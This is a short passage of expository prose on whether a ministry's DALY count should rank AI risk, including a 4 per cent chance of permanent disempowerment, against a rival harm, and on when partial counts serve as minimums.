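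But the minimum doesn't justify ranking AI below the rival, because a harm of at least 4 billion DALYs could still exceed the rival's 10 billion. If the ministry puts AI second, it is treating *w* as less than one third, and a defender of partial numbers should object to this as strongly as to a published weight of 0.33. The consistent course is to print "4 billion DALYs, plus a 4 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment, not counted" and leave AI unranked against the rival. A reader who thinks *w* is 0.5 can then add the missing 9 billion.

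The defence is much weaker for policies that trade one kind of harm for another. The treaty averts 2 billion DALYs, but everything the count leaves out makes the treaty look worse, so that figure is not a minimum for the good it does. At a weight of 0.2 the treaty does 2.5 billion more harm than good, yet a ministry that published only the DALYs would recommend it.
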